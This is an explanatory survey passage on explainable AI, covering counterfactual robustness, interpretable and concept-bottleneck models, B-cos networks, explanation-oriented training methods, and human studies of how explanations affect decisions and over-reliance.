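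More distant counterfactuals aren't always more robust, however. APΔS samples small random shifts in the network's weights and searches for a counterfactual that stays valid under nearly all of them. On HELOC, its counterfactuals required smaller changes than those from the standard search and were far more robust. On breast cancer, 94% of its counterfactuals stayed valid under small weight shifts, but only 11% did after retraining with a new random seed. Its guarantee covers only small shifts, and retraining with a new seed can produce very different weights even if most predictions stay the same. RNCE also guarantees validity only for small shifts, yet nearly all its counterfactuals stayed valid after retraining. Kostrzewa and Zięba warn that this result depends on how they retrained the networks, so it isn't part of the guarantee.

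A high validity rate can also leave out failures. For wine quality, 27% of the counterfactuals from a method called ROAR-LIME (unrelated to remove and retrain) did not work on the original network. Of the rest, 93% still worked after the update, so only 68% of requests led to advice that worked both before and after it. Similarly, APΔS ran out of time on about 10% of the breast cancer requests.

The benchmark covers only neural networks with numeric features, and it lets the search change every feature. A bank that holds age fixed or uses tree ensembles may get different results. For random forests, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites work by Forel and colleagues on finding counterfactuals that remain valid with a chosen probability when a team retrains the forest with new random numbers. A bank that retrains every month can check whether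 its advice still holds by running last month's counterfactuals through the new model.

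## Experiments that change the model to suit the explanation

A team can change a model so that the explanation method the team prefers works better. It can replace the model with a simpler one, split it into two stages, or change how its layers calculate or how it learns. These changes usually reduce accuracy somewhat, take extra computing time or require more labelled data.

Better scores after changing a model to suit the explanation don't prove that the explanations have become more faithful, because they now describe a different model. Suppose a saliency map used to spread over the background and now marks only the bird. The network may have stopped using the background, the method may describe the network more accurately, or the map may just look tidier. Shanklin and colleagues break every faithfulness test down into three choices: which inputs to compare, how to assess each comparison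 and how to combine the results. A fair comparison of explanations before and after a change keeps all three the same.

### Replacing the model

An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

risk = constant + f₁(debt) + f₂(income) + f₃(age) + …

A credit analyst can plot the curves and read off how much each feature contributed to an applicant's risk. The curves are the model, so the explanation is faithful by construction. The same is true of a small decision tree and of a scoring table that gives each feature a whole number of points and adds them up.

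This restriction reduces accuracy when features interact. Suppose high debt adds 0.3 to the risk of applicants with low incomes and nothing to the risk of anyone else. An additive model has to give high debt the same effect at every income. If all four combinations of high or low debt and income are equally common, the model's least-squares fit is off by 0.075 for each combination. Adding a joint function of debt and income removes the error, and the analyst can still read that function from a two-dimensional chart.

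*The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek, 2021) describes an additive model that Caruana and colleagues built to predict patients' risk of dying from pneumonia. The model had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk, probably because hospitals treat pneumonia patients with asthma more intensively. The researchers noticed the error and corrected it. If the explanation had come from LIME, the error could have been in LIME, but with an additive model it has to be in the model itself. The researchers found the problem because the explanation was both implausible and faithful to the model.

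A simple type of model isn't always easy to read. Markus and colleagues point out that a deep decision tree can be harder to interpret than a compact neural network, and that readers also have to understand the features a model uses.

### The dispute over accuracy

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, made the best-known case for interpretable models in 2019. She argued that an explanation that matched a black box completely would make the black box unnecessary, so a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. Such errors are hard to accept in decisions about bail or surgery. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by Rudin and colleagues, adds that models that are both simple and accurate exist for many real datasets. It also criticises other reviews for failing to distinguish between explaining a black box and designing an interpretable model.

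Rudin's argument is strongest against explanations that imitate the model, such as surrogates, and weaker against counterfactuals, which can be correct without reproducing the model.

The main argument for black boxes is that a team can use whichever model predicts best. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, accept that interpretable models are sometimes just as accurate, and preferable when they are, but consider using only these models a severe limitation. With a model-agnostic method, a team can also replace the model without changing the form of its explanations, or give different users different explanations of the same model. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) reports that many practitioners were reluctant to give up the accuracy of black boxes and preferred to explain them afterwards.

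In medicine, people can make ethical arguments for interpretable models and for more accurate ones. Markus and colleagues note that some researchers consider interpretable models the only good choice when the stakes are high. Others argue that giving up accuracy for an explanation is unethical, and in some experiments people preferred the more accurate system. For 10,000 patients, losing one percentage point of accuracy means 100 more wrong predictions. But a model can also score well on past records by following a dangerous rule. If patients with asthma really did die less often because of better care, correcting the model may make it safer to use even if its measured accuracy falls.

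The size of the loss depends on the data. Simple models are most likely to match complex ones on tables, where each column already means something. A sum of one-pixel functions can't recognise a face, because the effect of each pixel depends on the pixels around it. But complex models for tables have also improved, and tabular foundation models now often match or beat tree ensembles. A team can measure the loss on its own data by training both kinds of model and comparing them.

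Markus and colleagues turn this comparison into a procedure for developers in health care:

1. Decide how much explainability matters relative to accuracy. If it doesn't matter, use the most accurate model and don't explain it. If it is essential, use an interpretable model.
2. If explainability matters somewhat, test whether a complex model predicts substantially better than an interpretable one. If it doesn't, use the interpretable one.
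3. If it does, use the complex model with post-hoc explanations. Choose a surrogate model if faithfulness matters more, and feature attributions or examples if interpretability matters more.

The answer to the last question depends on why someone wants an explanation. Developers looking for faults or new medical knowledge need a faithful explanation, while a doctor who has to justify a decision to a patient needs one that is easy to understand.

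The recommendation is based on a comparison of four properties. Clarity means that an explanation gives a single reason, and gives similar reasons for similar patients. Parsimony means that it is short. Completeness here means that a reader could calculate the model's output from it, and soundness means that it is true of the model.

| Explanation of one prediction | Clarity | Parsimony | Completeness | Soundness |
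|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model | Guaranteed, unless its rules overlap | Measurable | Guaranteed | Guaranteed |
| Surrogate, such as LIME | No metric found | Measurable | Guaranteed | Measurable |
| Attribution, such as SHAP | Measurable | Guaranteed if the features are understandable | No metric found | Measurable |
| Example, such as a counterfactual | No metric found | Guaranteed if the example is understandable | No metric found | No metric found |

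The case for surrogates is weaker than it appears in the table. A surrogate is complete in the sense that it always produces an output, but that output can be wrong. LIME, for example, predicted a score of 1.07 for a model capped at 1. The table's entries for counterfactuals are also out of date, because researchers now measure how often counterfactuals stay valid. Markus and colleagues call their procedure a proposal that still needs testing in practice.

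### Splitting the model

A team that needs a neural network to process images can still make the final decision interpretable. In a concept bottleneck model, the first stage predicts concepts that people have named and labelled, such as "shadow on the left lung", and the second stage decides from those concepts alone. *FaCT* (2025) groups these models with part-prototype networks, which measure how closely patches of the image resemble learned examples. The exam software that Krutský and colleagues imagine has a similar structure.

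In a bottleneck model, information can reach the diagnosis only through the concepts. A concept score calculated after training gives no such guarantee, because a classifier may detect "shadow" in an inner layer even though the network never uses that information for its diagnosis. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) traces this problem to ordinary training, which optimises only the prediction.

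This structure also makes counterfactuals usable on images. A search over concepts returns a statement such as "without the shadow, the model would have predicted a healthy lung", rather than a picture that looks unchanged. Ten yes/no concepts give only 1,024 combinations, so a program can run the second stage on all of them and prove which counterfactual is nearest. The team has to exclude any impossible combinations, such as a large shadow on a lung with no shadow.

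The explanation is exact only for the second stage. If the first stage gets each of ten concepts right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all ten right for only 60% of scans. In the other scans, it may detect a shadow that isn't there, and the explanation may correctly show that the diagnosis depended on that shadow. A radiologist can correct the concept and run the second stage again, which she couldn't do with a saliency map. But she still doesn't know why the first stage detected a shadow, so the team may also need a saliency map for that stage.

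Information outside the named concepts can also leak through them. Suppose the first stage gives a shadow a probability of 0.90 on scans without the hospital's printed label and 0.99 on scans with it. The second stage can then learn to diagnose disease only above 0.95. The explanation would cite only the shadow, even though the diagnosis depended on the printed label. Training both stages together for accurate diagnoses encourages this, because it adjusts the first stage to pass on any information that improves the diagnosis.

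Training the first stage only on the concept labels removes that reward, and rounding its outputs to 0 or 1 removes the extra decimals. Either remedy can lower accuracy if the named concepts aren't enough for the diagnosis. To test for leakage, a team can replace the predicted concepts with a radiologist's values. If the diagnoses get worse even though the radiologist's values are more accurate, the second stage was probably using information in the predicted values other than the concepts themselves.

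Concept models also need people to label the concepts. In *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) add that these models often predict less accurately than unrestricted networks.

### Changing how the layers calculate

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, keep a single deep network but change the calculation in each neuron. An ordinary neuron multiplies its inputs x by its weights w and adds up the results. A B-cos neuron has weights of length 1 and calculates

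output = ‖x‖ × |cos(x, w)|^B × the sign of cos(x, w)

where cos(x, w) is 1 if the inputs and weights point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For B = 1 this is an ordinary weighted sum. A larger B reduces the output of neurons whose weights match the input poorly.

With B = 2 and the input (3, 4), which has length 5, a neuron with weights (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.6 and outputs 5 × 0.36 = 1.8, compared with 3 for an ordinary neuron with the same weights. Weights of (0.6, 0.8) point in the same direction as the input and give the maximum output of 5. Training rewards large outputs for the correct class, so it pushes the weights towards patterns typical of that class.

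Each neuron's output is also a weighted sum whose weights depend on the input. In the second case the inputs contribute 1.8 and 3.2, which add up to 5. A whole layer is therefore a matrix that depends on its input, and multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives a single matrix W(x) with

f(x) = W(x) x

The saliency map shows the terms of this sum. One backward pass computes it, without a baseline or any samples.

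An ordinary ReLU network also has an exact summary for each input, f(x) = W(x) x + b(x), where W(x) is its gradient, as Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) point out in *B-cosification*. B-cos networks have no bias term b(x), so the contributions account for the whole output. Their larger advantage is that their summaries are easier to read, because the weights align with visible patterns. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the design to graphs, likewise finds that the summary of a ReLU network generally lacks this alignment.

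An exact summary also doesn't show what would happen if a feature were missing. For the neuron with weights (1, 0), the second input contributes 0, but setting it to 0 raises the output from 1.8 to 3 because the remaining input now points in the same direction as the weights. The map is faithful to how the network added up its output, but a deletion test could give a different result.

Böhle and colleagues applied the design to several common image networks and report similar accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The built-in explanations scored better than post-hoc methods on the same networks. These networks take three extra colour channels, so a black pixel is encoded as (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) instead of (0, 0, 0), which lets the map highlight black areas.

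The alignment may change what the explanation shows. In a two-class example, Böhle and colleagues found that the weights of an ordinary linear classifier depended on both classes, while a large B made the weights point to the centre of one class regardless of the other. The resulting explanation shows what a picture has in common with its class, so a birdwatcher who wants to know what distinguishes two similar species may need a different explanation.

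Training a large network from scratch can cost millions of dollars, so Arya and colleagues convert existing networks into B-cos networks. They first rewrite the network without changing its outputs. For example, they halve the first layer's weights and copy them, with the sign reversed, to the extra colour channels. They then raise B from 1 to 2, remove the biases and continue training so that the network recovers its accuracy. Compared with training a B-cos network from scratch, conversion reached the same accuracy 4.7 times faster for one convolutional network and 9 times faster for one vision transformer. The converted networks were often more accurate than the originals. The method also worked on CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions.

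The converted network is a new model, so its explanations don't necessarily apply to the old one. A hospital that wants to use them has to deploy the new network and repeat the validation.

On medical images, how B-cos explanations compare with Grad-CAM depends on the measure. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) compares explanations with regions marked on the scans. In one set of results, Grad-CAM on an ordinary network had an overlap score of 15.6%, while the built-in explanations of three B-cos networks scored only 1.6 to 4.6%. The share of the attribution that fell inside the marked regions was similar, at 14.1% for Grad-CAM and 13.2 to 16.2% for the B-cos networks. Fine-grained maps that mark scattered pixels can't cover a large region, which may explain the low overlap. Both measures test plausibility, meaning agreement with the marked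 regions, so neither can show which explanation is more faithful.

*FaCT* combines B-cos layers with sparse autoencoders, which find concepts in several layers of the network. It then traces each concept back to the pixels. This tracing addresses the first stage of a bottleneck model, where the step from pixels to concepts is unexplained, but someone still has to work out what the concepts mean.

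### Retraining only the last layer

A much smaller change can also transform a saliency map. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) froze image networks that had already learned general visual features and trained only a new classifier on top, which contained less than 10% of the parameters. They compared two loss functions, the formulas that training tries to minimise. With cross-entropy, the usual choice, the class probabilities must sum to 1, so raising one lowers the total for the others. Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes/no decision.

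To test the maps, the researchers arranged pictures of different classes in a grid and measured how much of the positive attribution for a class fell on the picture of that class. With relevance propagation, binary cross-entropy raised this share from 52% to 92% for a network trained on unlabelled pictures with a method called DINO, and from 19% to 51% for CLIP. The accuracy of three vision transformers changed by between −1.2 and +0.4 percentage points. Gradient times input and Grad-CAM improved consistently only on B-cos networks.

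This effect occurs because cross-entropy does not change when the same amount is added to the scores of all classes. Suppose a classifier receives two features, wool and grass, both with a value of 1. It gives "sheep" the weights (2, 0) and "car" the weights (0, 0), so the scores are 2 and 0 and the probability of a sheep is 88%. Adding 3 to the grass weight of both classes changes the scores to 5 and 3, but the probability stays at 88%. The attribution for "sheep" changes from (2, 0) to (2, 3), so the map now highlights the grass.

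Gairola and colleagues built two classifiers for the same network that always gave the same probabilities, but their relevance maps scored 65.7% and 11.9% on the grid test. Cross-entropy is the same for both classifiers. Binary cross-entropy can differ, because a score of 3 for "car", for example, would mean a 95% probability of a car and incur a large penalty if the image contained no car.

The higher score doesn't mean that relevance propagation has become more faithful. Each map can be correct for the score it explains. In the second classifier, the grass did add 3 to the sheep's score, but it added the same amount to the car's. The new loss makes the score more specific to its class, which brings the map closer to the question that users ask. A team that can't retrain the last layer could subtract the map for "car" from the map for "sheep", which cancels out the shared part for methods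 whose maps are weighted sums of the maps for individual features.

A more complex classifier can improve both accuracy and the maps. Replacing the single linear layer on the DINO network with three B-cos layers raised accuracy from 70.6 to 73.1% and the grid score for integrated gradients from 70 to 89%. Ordinary layers in the same place lowered the grid score on ImageNet, so the gain did not come from extra complexity alone.

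### Training a model to withstand erasure

Bhalla and colleagues train a network to cope with the partly blank images that make deletion tests hard to interpret. Their method, Distractor Erasure Tuning (DiET), looks for the smallest set of pixels that is enough to preserve the output. If m is 1 for the pixels to keep and 0 for the rest, and q is a replacement colour, the reduced image is

x_s = m × x + (1 − m) × q

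The program alternates between two steps. It first shrinks the mask m while trying to keep f(x_s) close to f(x). It then adjusts the network to bring the two outputs closer together, with a penalty for departing from the original network's predictions. Over several rounds, the network learns to ignore the erasure of pixels that carry no information about the class.

In one experiment, the researchers added a barely visible patch of noise to every chest X-ray labelled "normal". When they moved the patches to the pneumonia scans, the original network's accuracy fell from 100% to 0%, which confirmed that it relied only on the patch. The table shows how well each explanation overlapped with the patch, and with the relevant digit in a second dataset that also contained smaller, irrelevant digits. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

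| Method | X-rays with a noise patch | Digits among distractors |
|---|---|---|
| DiET | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| FullGrad, a gradient method that includes biases | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Input gradient | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.00 | 0.30 |

The X-ray result is good evidence of greater faithfulness because the correct answer was a patch of noise, which no radiologist would have chosen. The evidence from deletion tests is weaker because DiET trains the network on a task very similar to the test.

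The tuned networks gave the same predictions as the originals for at least 99.5% of images in all three datasets. Two networks can agree this often and still use different features, so the masks reliably describe only the tuned network. But the masks also generally did better than gradient maps when the researchers tested them on the original networks, which suggests that the tuned and original networks used similar features.

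The proof that DiET finds the right pixels assumes an ideal classifier and an image without redundant signals. If either of two objects is enough to identify the class, the smallest mask keeps only one of them. DiET also needs the original network and its full training data. Its masks show which pixels mattered, but not whether they counted for or against the prediction.

### Adversarial and counterfactual training

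Adversarial training trains a network on slightly altered inputs that would otherwise fool it, paired with the correct labels. This makes the network less sensitive to tiny changes, so a counterfactual search can no longer succeed by making an invisible change. Smoother models also meet some of the conditions under which explanations are provably informative. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which such networks had more meaningful counterfactuals. The invisible counterfactuals of an ordinary network are just as faithful, so adversarial training makes counterfactuals more plausible rather than more faithful. It does this by changing what the network responds to.

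Counterfactual training pursues this goal directly. During training, the program searches for counterfactuals to some of the training cases and adds their faults to the loss:

loss = prediction error + λ₁ [s(x′) − s(x⁺)] + λ₂ × error on altered inputs

Here s is the network's score for the desired class, x′ is a finished counterfactual and x⁺ is a real case from that class. A further penalty keeps the scores from growing too large. Suppose a bank's model would accept an applicant with a combination of debt and income that no successful borrower has had. The middle term lowers the score of that combination and raises the scores of real borrowers, so later searches have to end closer to a real case. The altered inputs in the last term are unfinished counterfactuals that have changed only slightly, and producing them takes almost no extra computation.

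The team can also protect features that applicants can't change, such as age. The program then ignores any difference in age between x′ and x⁺, so training has to make the network's counterfactuals realistic through the other features. Altmeyer and colleagues prove that this makes a linear classifier relatively less sensitive to the protected feature if the data follow certain normal distributions.

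They tested the method on nine datasets, four of them artificial. The table shows results for the other five. Implausibility is the average distance from real cases in the desired class, and cost is the distance from the original input when some features are protected. The last two columns show how often the search found a valid counterfactual with no features protected.

| Dataset | Implausibility | Cost | Valid, ordinary training | Valid, counterfactual training |
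|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | No clear change | No clear change | 99% | 68% |
| California housing | −11% | −44% | 100% | 100% |
| Credit card default | −10% | +18% | 100% | 72% |
| Give Me Some Credit | −11% | −66% | 100% | 94% |
| Handwritten digits | −6% | +35% | 100% | 100% |

The changes in implausibility and cost cover only valid counterfactuals, so they leave out failed searches. On the credit card default data, 28% of requests produced no usable advice, and the advice for the rest required larger changes than before. Altmeyer and colleagues reply that a longer search finds more valid counterfactuals, and that even valid advice can require changes too large to make. They also consider larger changes an unavoidable consequence of plausibility, because the counterfactuals that require the smallest changes are often unrealistic.

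Accuracy on unaltered data stayed about the same except on Give Me Some Credit, where it fell substantially. The ordinary network's accuracy on that dataset fell especially fast under small changes to the input, so the researchers suspect the network had relied on meaningless patterns. The new networks were much more accurate than the ordinary ones on altered inputs. Training takes longer, but preliminary results suggest that using the method only for the second half of training also helps.

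Protecting age had mixed results. According to integrated gradients, the network's sensitivity to age fell from 0.20 to 0 on the credit card default dataset but rose from 0.16 to 0.71 on Give Me Some Credit. The less demanding advice on the second dataset is therefore not evidence that the network relies less on age. Even a sensitivity of 0 doesn't rule out indirect use, because another feature, such as years in employment, may carry much of the same information.

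The list of protected features also affects who can follow the advice. If the bank treats education as changeable, the network may learn to base its counterfactuals on education, and "complete a degree" is harder to follow for an applicant who can't afford to stop working.

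## Studies of people using explanations

Researchers also test explanations on people, because a proof or a deletion test can't show whether anyone understands an explanation. Some studies ask participants how much they trust or like an explanation. Others set a task with a right answer, such as predicting the model's output, spotting its errors, finding a cue it shouldn't use, or making a decision with the model's help.

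Users' ratings of an explanation are a poor substitute for testing how well they understand it. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies. In one of them, 27 ophthalmologists looked at six kinds of AI output, and their actual understanding of the outputs often differed from their own estimates of it.

### How often researchers involve people

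Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a literature database. Only 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. The researchers checked those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of all the papers found, had tested an explanation on people.

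The true share is probably higher, because nobody checked the other 18,001 papers and the search phrases did not include "user study", a common name for such tests. A later review, *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, includes 229 papers with experiments on people. Nauta and colleagues' higher figure, one paper in five, covers only new methods at selected conferences. Suh and colleagues' exact percentage is unreliable, but they note that even a tenfold error would bring it to only 7%, so tests with people are clearly the exception.

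Many of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen papers did not report the number of participants, and several relied on two or three experts. Some researchers asked only a yes-or-no question about whether the explanation was explainable. Others compared their explanation with an obviously worse one that contained grammatical errors.

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková et al., 2025) examines what researchers measured in 82 user studies. Most of the quantitative studies used questionnaires with fixed answers or observed what participants did. Of the 82 studies, 29 measured trust, 23 measured how well people did their task, and two measured reliance, the willingness to leave a task to the machine. Twenty-five measured whether the explanation contained what participants expected, but only one measured whether it was correct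 about the model. A study that measures only expectations tests plausibility, and its participants may have approved of a false explanation.

### Predicting the model and finding its faults

In a prediction task, participants study explanations and then predict what the model will do with a new input. Suppose a participant learns that each signal in the exam software has a Shapley value of 0.5. If the second voice stops, she may expect the score to fall to 0.5, but it stays at 1. If she had instead seen an anchor showing that a turned face is enough to trigger the alarm, she would correctly predict that the alarm still sounds.

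Participants also have to predict the model's mistakes to do well on this task, so a high score doesn't show that they would make better decisions. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) excluded 15 articles with such tasks from a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) to keep the remaining studies comparable.

Rahimi and Jain (2022), in *Testing the effectiveness of saliency-based explainability in NLP using randomized survey-based experiments*, tested saliency maps for text. They showed 56 people ten product and restaurant reviews that a language model had classified as positive or negative. In five reviews, they highlighted the five words that the model's gradients ranked highest. In the other five, they highlighted random words from outside the top five. Participants judged whether the highlighted words strongly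 suggested the model's classification. They answered yes 80% of the time for the gradient-based highlights and 52% of the time for the random ones.

Participants could tell real highlights from random ones, but not well. Rahimi and Jain suspect that people who have already seen a prediction look for ways to justify it. The experiment can't confirm this, because a random word may fit by accident, such as "refund" in a complaint. The real and random highlights were also on different reviews, which may explain some of the difference in how participants judged them. Everyone saw both kinds, so there was no separate control group. Participants were asked whether the words fitted the prediction, so their answers measure plausibility rather than knowledge of the model.

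In the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin tested whether explanations helped people find a spurious cue. They trained a classifier on pictures in which wolves stood in snow and huskies did not, so it learned to recognise snow. After seeing ten predictions, 12 of 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning mentioned snow as a possible cue. After also seeing the explanations, 25 did, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. No control group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so the second look may have helped. Snow is also easy to recognise once an explanation highlights it, unlike a faint scanner artefact.

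### Decisions with and without an explanation

Haag's meta-analysis covers 33 studies from 27 articles, in which people made decisions with two possible outcomes. Its measure of effect is Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. People who received predictions with explanations did considerably better than people with no help (g = 0.52, about 4,600 participants). But most of that gain came from the predictions, and people with explanations did only slightly better than people who received predictions alone (g = 0.09, about 7,700 participants). If scores follow a normal distribution, a random person with a prediction and an explanation does better than a random person with only a prediction 52.5% of the time.

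Studies with a high risk of bias reported a larger gain (0.28) than those with a low risk (0.05, not statistically significant), so the true benefit may be smaller than 0.09. A trial with two separate groups needs about 1,900 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09. The median study in the review by Ud Din and colleagues had ten clinicians, so one such study is not strong evidence, whether it finds a large gain or a null result.

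Other researchers ask whether a person and a model together do better than either does alone. For example, a doctor might diagnose 70% of cases correctly alone, 78% with the model's predictions and 79% with explanations as well. The explanations would help slightly, but if the model alone diagnosed 85% correctly, the hospital would get more correct diagnoses without the doctor. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* that combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

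In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined results from 420 papers and found a similar pattern for generative AI, such as chatbots. The gain over people working alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation. However, the experiments with and without explanations may have differed in other ways, and the researchers call this result exploratory. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and people checked only small samples of their work.

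Many experiments may give people too little chance to learn when to trust a model. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis. In a typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in one session and never learned which answers were correct. Only ten studies gave this feedback in any condition. With explanations but no feedback, people and models together did worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better, though the data are also compatible with no gain.

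Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only if people can learn from feedback how reliable the model is. This is plausible, but none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the result. Useful feedback may also be hard to provide at work. A bank may not know for years whether a borrower will repay, and it never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

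| Comparison | Source | Effect (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions with explanations, against no help | Haag | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Predictions with explanations, against predictions alone | Haag | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, in studies with a low risk of bias | Haag | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
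| Person with generative AI, against the better of the two alone | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |
| Person with AI and explanations but no feedback, against the better of the two alone | Berger and colleagues | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| The same, with feedback | Berger and colleagues | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Many experiments use crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. In *AutoAnalysis*, crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other participants did. Results from crowdworkers may therefore underestimate what a trained loan officer would gain, although the difference could also come from the tasks they were given.

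### Explanations of medical images

In one study in the review by Ud Din and colleagues, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without help, then with a model's predictions, and finally with SmoothGrad maps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions and to 88.5% with the maps. The last increase was not statistically significant, and practice may also have raised accuracy because the conditions came in a fixed order.

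Ud Din and colleagues report that explanations had a positive effect on decisions in 23 of the 34 studies that explicitly measured this effect. They cite the neurosurgeons' improvement from 82.5% to 88.5% as an example, although nearly all of that improvement came from the predictions. The count therefore overstates the evidence for explanations. They rate about 60% of the studies as at high risk of bias, mainly because of small samples.

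In another experiment, 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma with a model's predictions and with explanations designed to resemble those of a dermatologist. According to *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, the explanations raised balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for diseased and healthy cases, from 79.9% to 82.7% (effect size 0.29). Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

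More detail can also make explanations less useful. When researchers gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations for breast cancer diagnoses, the clinicians found them harder to understand and became less accurate. Their trust did not change, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the problem.

Laboratory results may not apply in a hospital. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiographers and students viewed images one at a time on their own devices, although a radiographer at work would refer to all of them. Their accuracy was lower than the researchers had expected. When researchers tested Grad-CAM maps in a working emergency department, the 45 physicians there did not change their diagnoses, even though the model was accurate.

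### Counterfactual, causal and feature-based explanations

Studies that compare types of explanation can reach different conclusions depending on whether they measure ratings or decisions. In the largest study that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, 118 people were randomly assigned to receive counterfactual images, LIME explanations or relevance propagation maps. The counterfactual group scored higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction, and the effect on satisfaction was large. But the participants were not medical experts, and a counterfactual image may help a layperson see what a disease looks like, which a radiologist already knows.

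Haag's meta-analysis found no significant difference in decision accuracy between types of explanation. Compared with predictions alone, the effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, a group that also included anchors. The interval for this group runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so these explanations may still help or harm decisions to some extent. The tasks were classifications, so the result is not evidence against using counterfactuals to show a loan applicant what to change.

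A causal explanation states what led to a decision, such as "The bank refused the loan because your debt exceeds 20,000 euros." It doesn't guarantee that paying off some debt would be enough to get the loan, so it can give people a different idea of the model than a counterfactual does. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites a study in which causal explanations helped participants recognise that an AI system was unreliable when it was wrong. This result is about detecting errors, so it doesn't show that causal explanations improve decisions more than counterfactuals do.

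The type of explanation may also matter less than the AI's confidence. Cau and Spano compared explanations of single predictions with explanations of the whole model in two controlled studies, one on loans and one on job candidates. When they analysed decision accuracy and over-reliance, the AI's confidence was the strongest predictor in both tasks.

### Following wrong advice

Over-reliance means following wrong advice from a model. An explanation can increase over-reliance and still raise users' average accuracy. Suppose a model chooses between two diagnoses and is right in 80 of 100 cases. Without explanations, doctors accept 68 of the 80 correct predictions and 8 of the 20 wrong ones, and so diagnose 80 cases correctly. With explanations, they accept 74 correct predictions and 12 wrong ones, and so diagnose 82 cases correctly, even though they accept 50% more wrong predictions.

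The result also depends on how often the model is wrong, which experimenters set by choosing the model and the cases. If the same doctors moved to a hospital where the model was right only half the time, and they accepted its advice at the same rates, explanations would lower their accuracy from about 73% to 66%. Readers cannot detect this risk if a study reports only average accuracy.

Only six of the 51 imaging studies tested directly for over-reliance, by measuring whether explanations made people safer or more likely to accept errors. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians accepted 86% of the predictions that the researchers knew to be wrong. To find out how much of this the explanations caused, researchers would need to compare that rate with the rate for the same predictions without explanations.

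The two studies that found a benefit used designs intended to keep people from automatically accepting the AI's advice. One made the advice harder to accept quickly, and the other presented contrasting explanations. A hospital that adds an ordinary heat map to each prediction can't assume it will get the same benefit.

Fluent text carries a similar risk. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites studies in which explanations in ordinary language that supported the AI's prediction led users to rely on the AI too much. Users tended to believe plausible text without checking its accuracy or logic. This matters for language models because they can produce a convincing reason for almost any answer.

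### When an explanation matches what an expert knows

When a map matches a radiologist's own knowledge, how much she learns about the model depends on how faithful the method is. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that the model looks at signs of disease and a 20% chance that it relies on the hospital's printed label. A faithful method might mark the diseased area in 90% of scans if the model looks at signs of disease and in 20% if it relies on the label. By Bayes' rule, a match then raises her 80% estimate to 95%, and a mismatch lowers it to 33%.

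If the method instead marks whatever stands out in the image, whichever model it explains, it might mark the diseased area in 90% of scans in both cases. A match should then leave her estimate at 80%. But she can't tell this map from a faithful one, so she may wrongly find it reassuring.

Even a faithful map shows only where the model found information, not what it used there. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* lists surgical staples, skin markings and pen annotations among the misleading features that models can learn. If a doctor has drawn a circle around a mole, a coarse map would highlight the area where a dermatologist expects the model to look, even if the model had responded only to the ink. The article also warns that maps are especially persuasive when they agree with clinical intuition. This warning is based on known weaknesses of the maps, not on an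 experiment with clinicians.

There is some evidence that people become more confident when an explanation matches their own judgment. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues quote a study whose participants said they continued confidently because the regions the system marked matched their own. People may also overlook a mismatch. In *AI Knows Best?*, most participants who saw a flawed explanation for a correct decision tried to reconcile the two instead of doubting the decision. They were more likely to question the decision if a visual and a written explanation contradicted each other.

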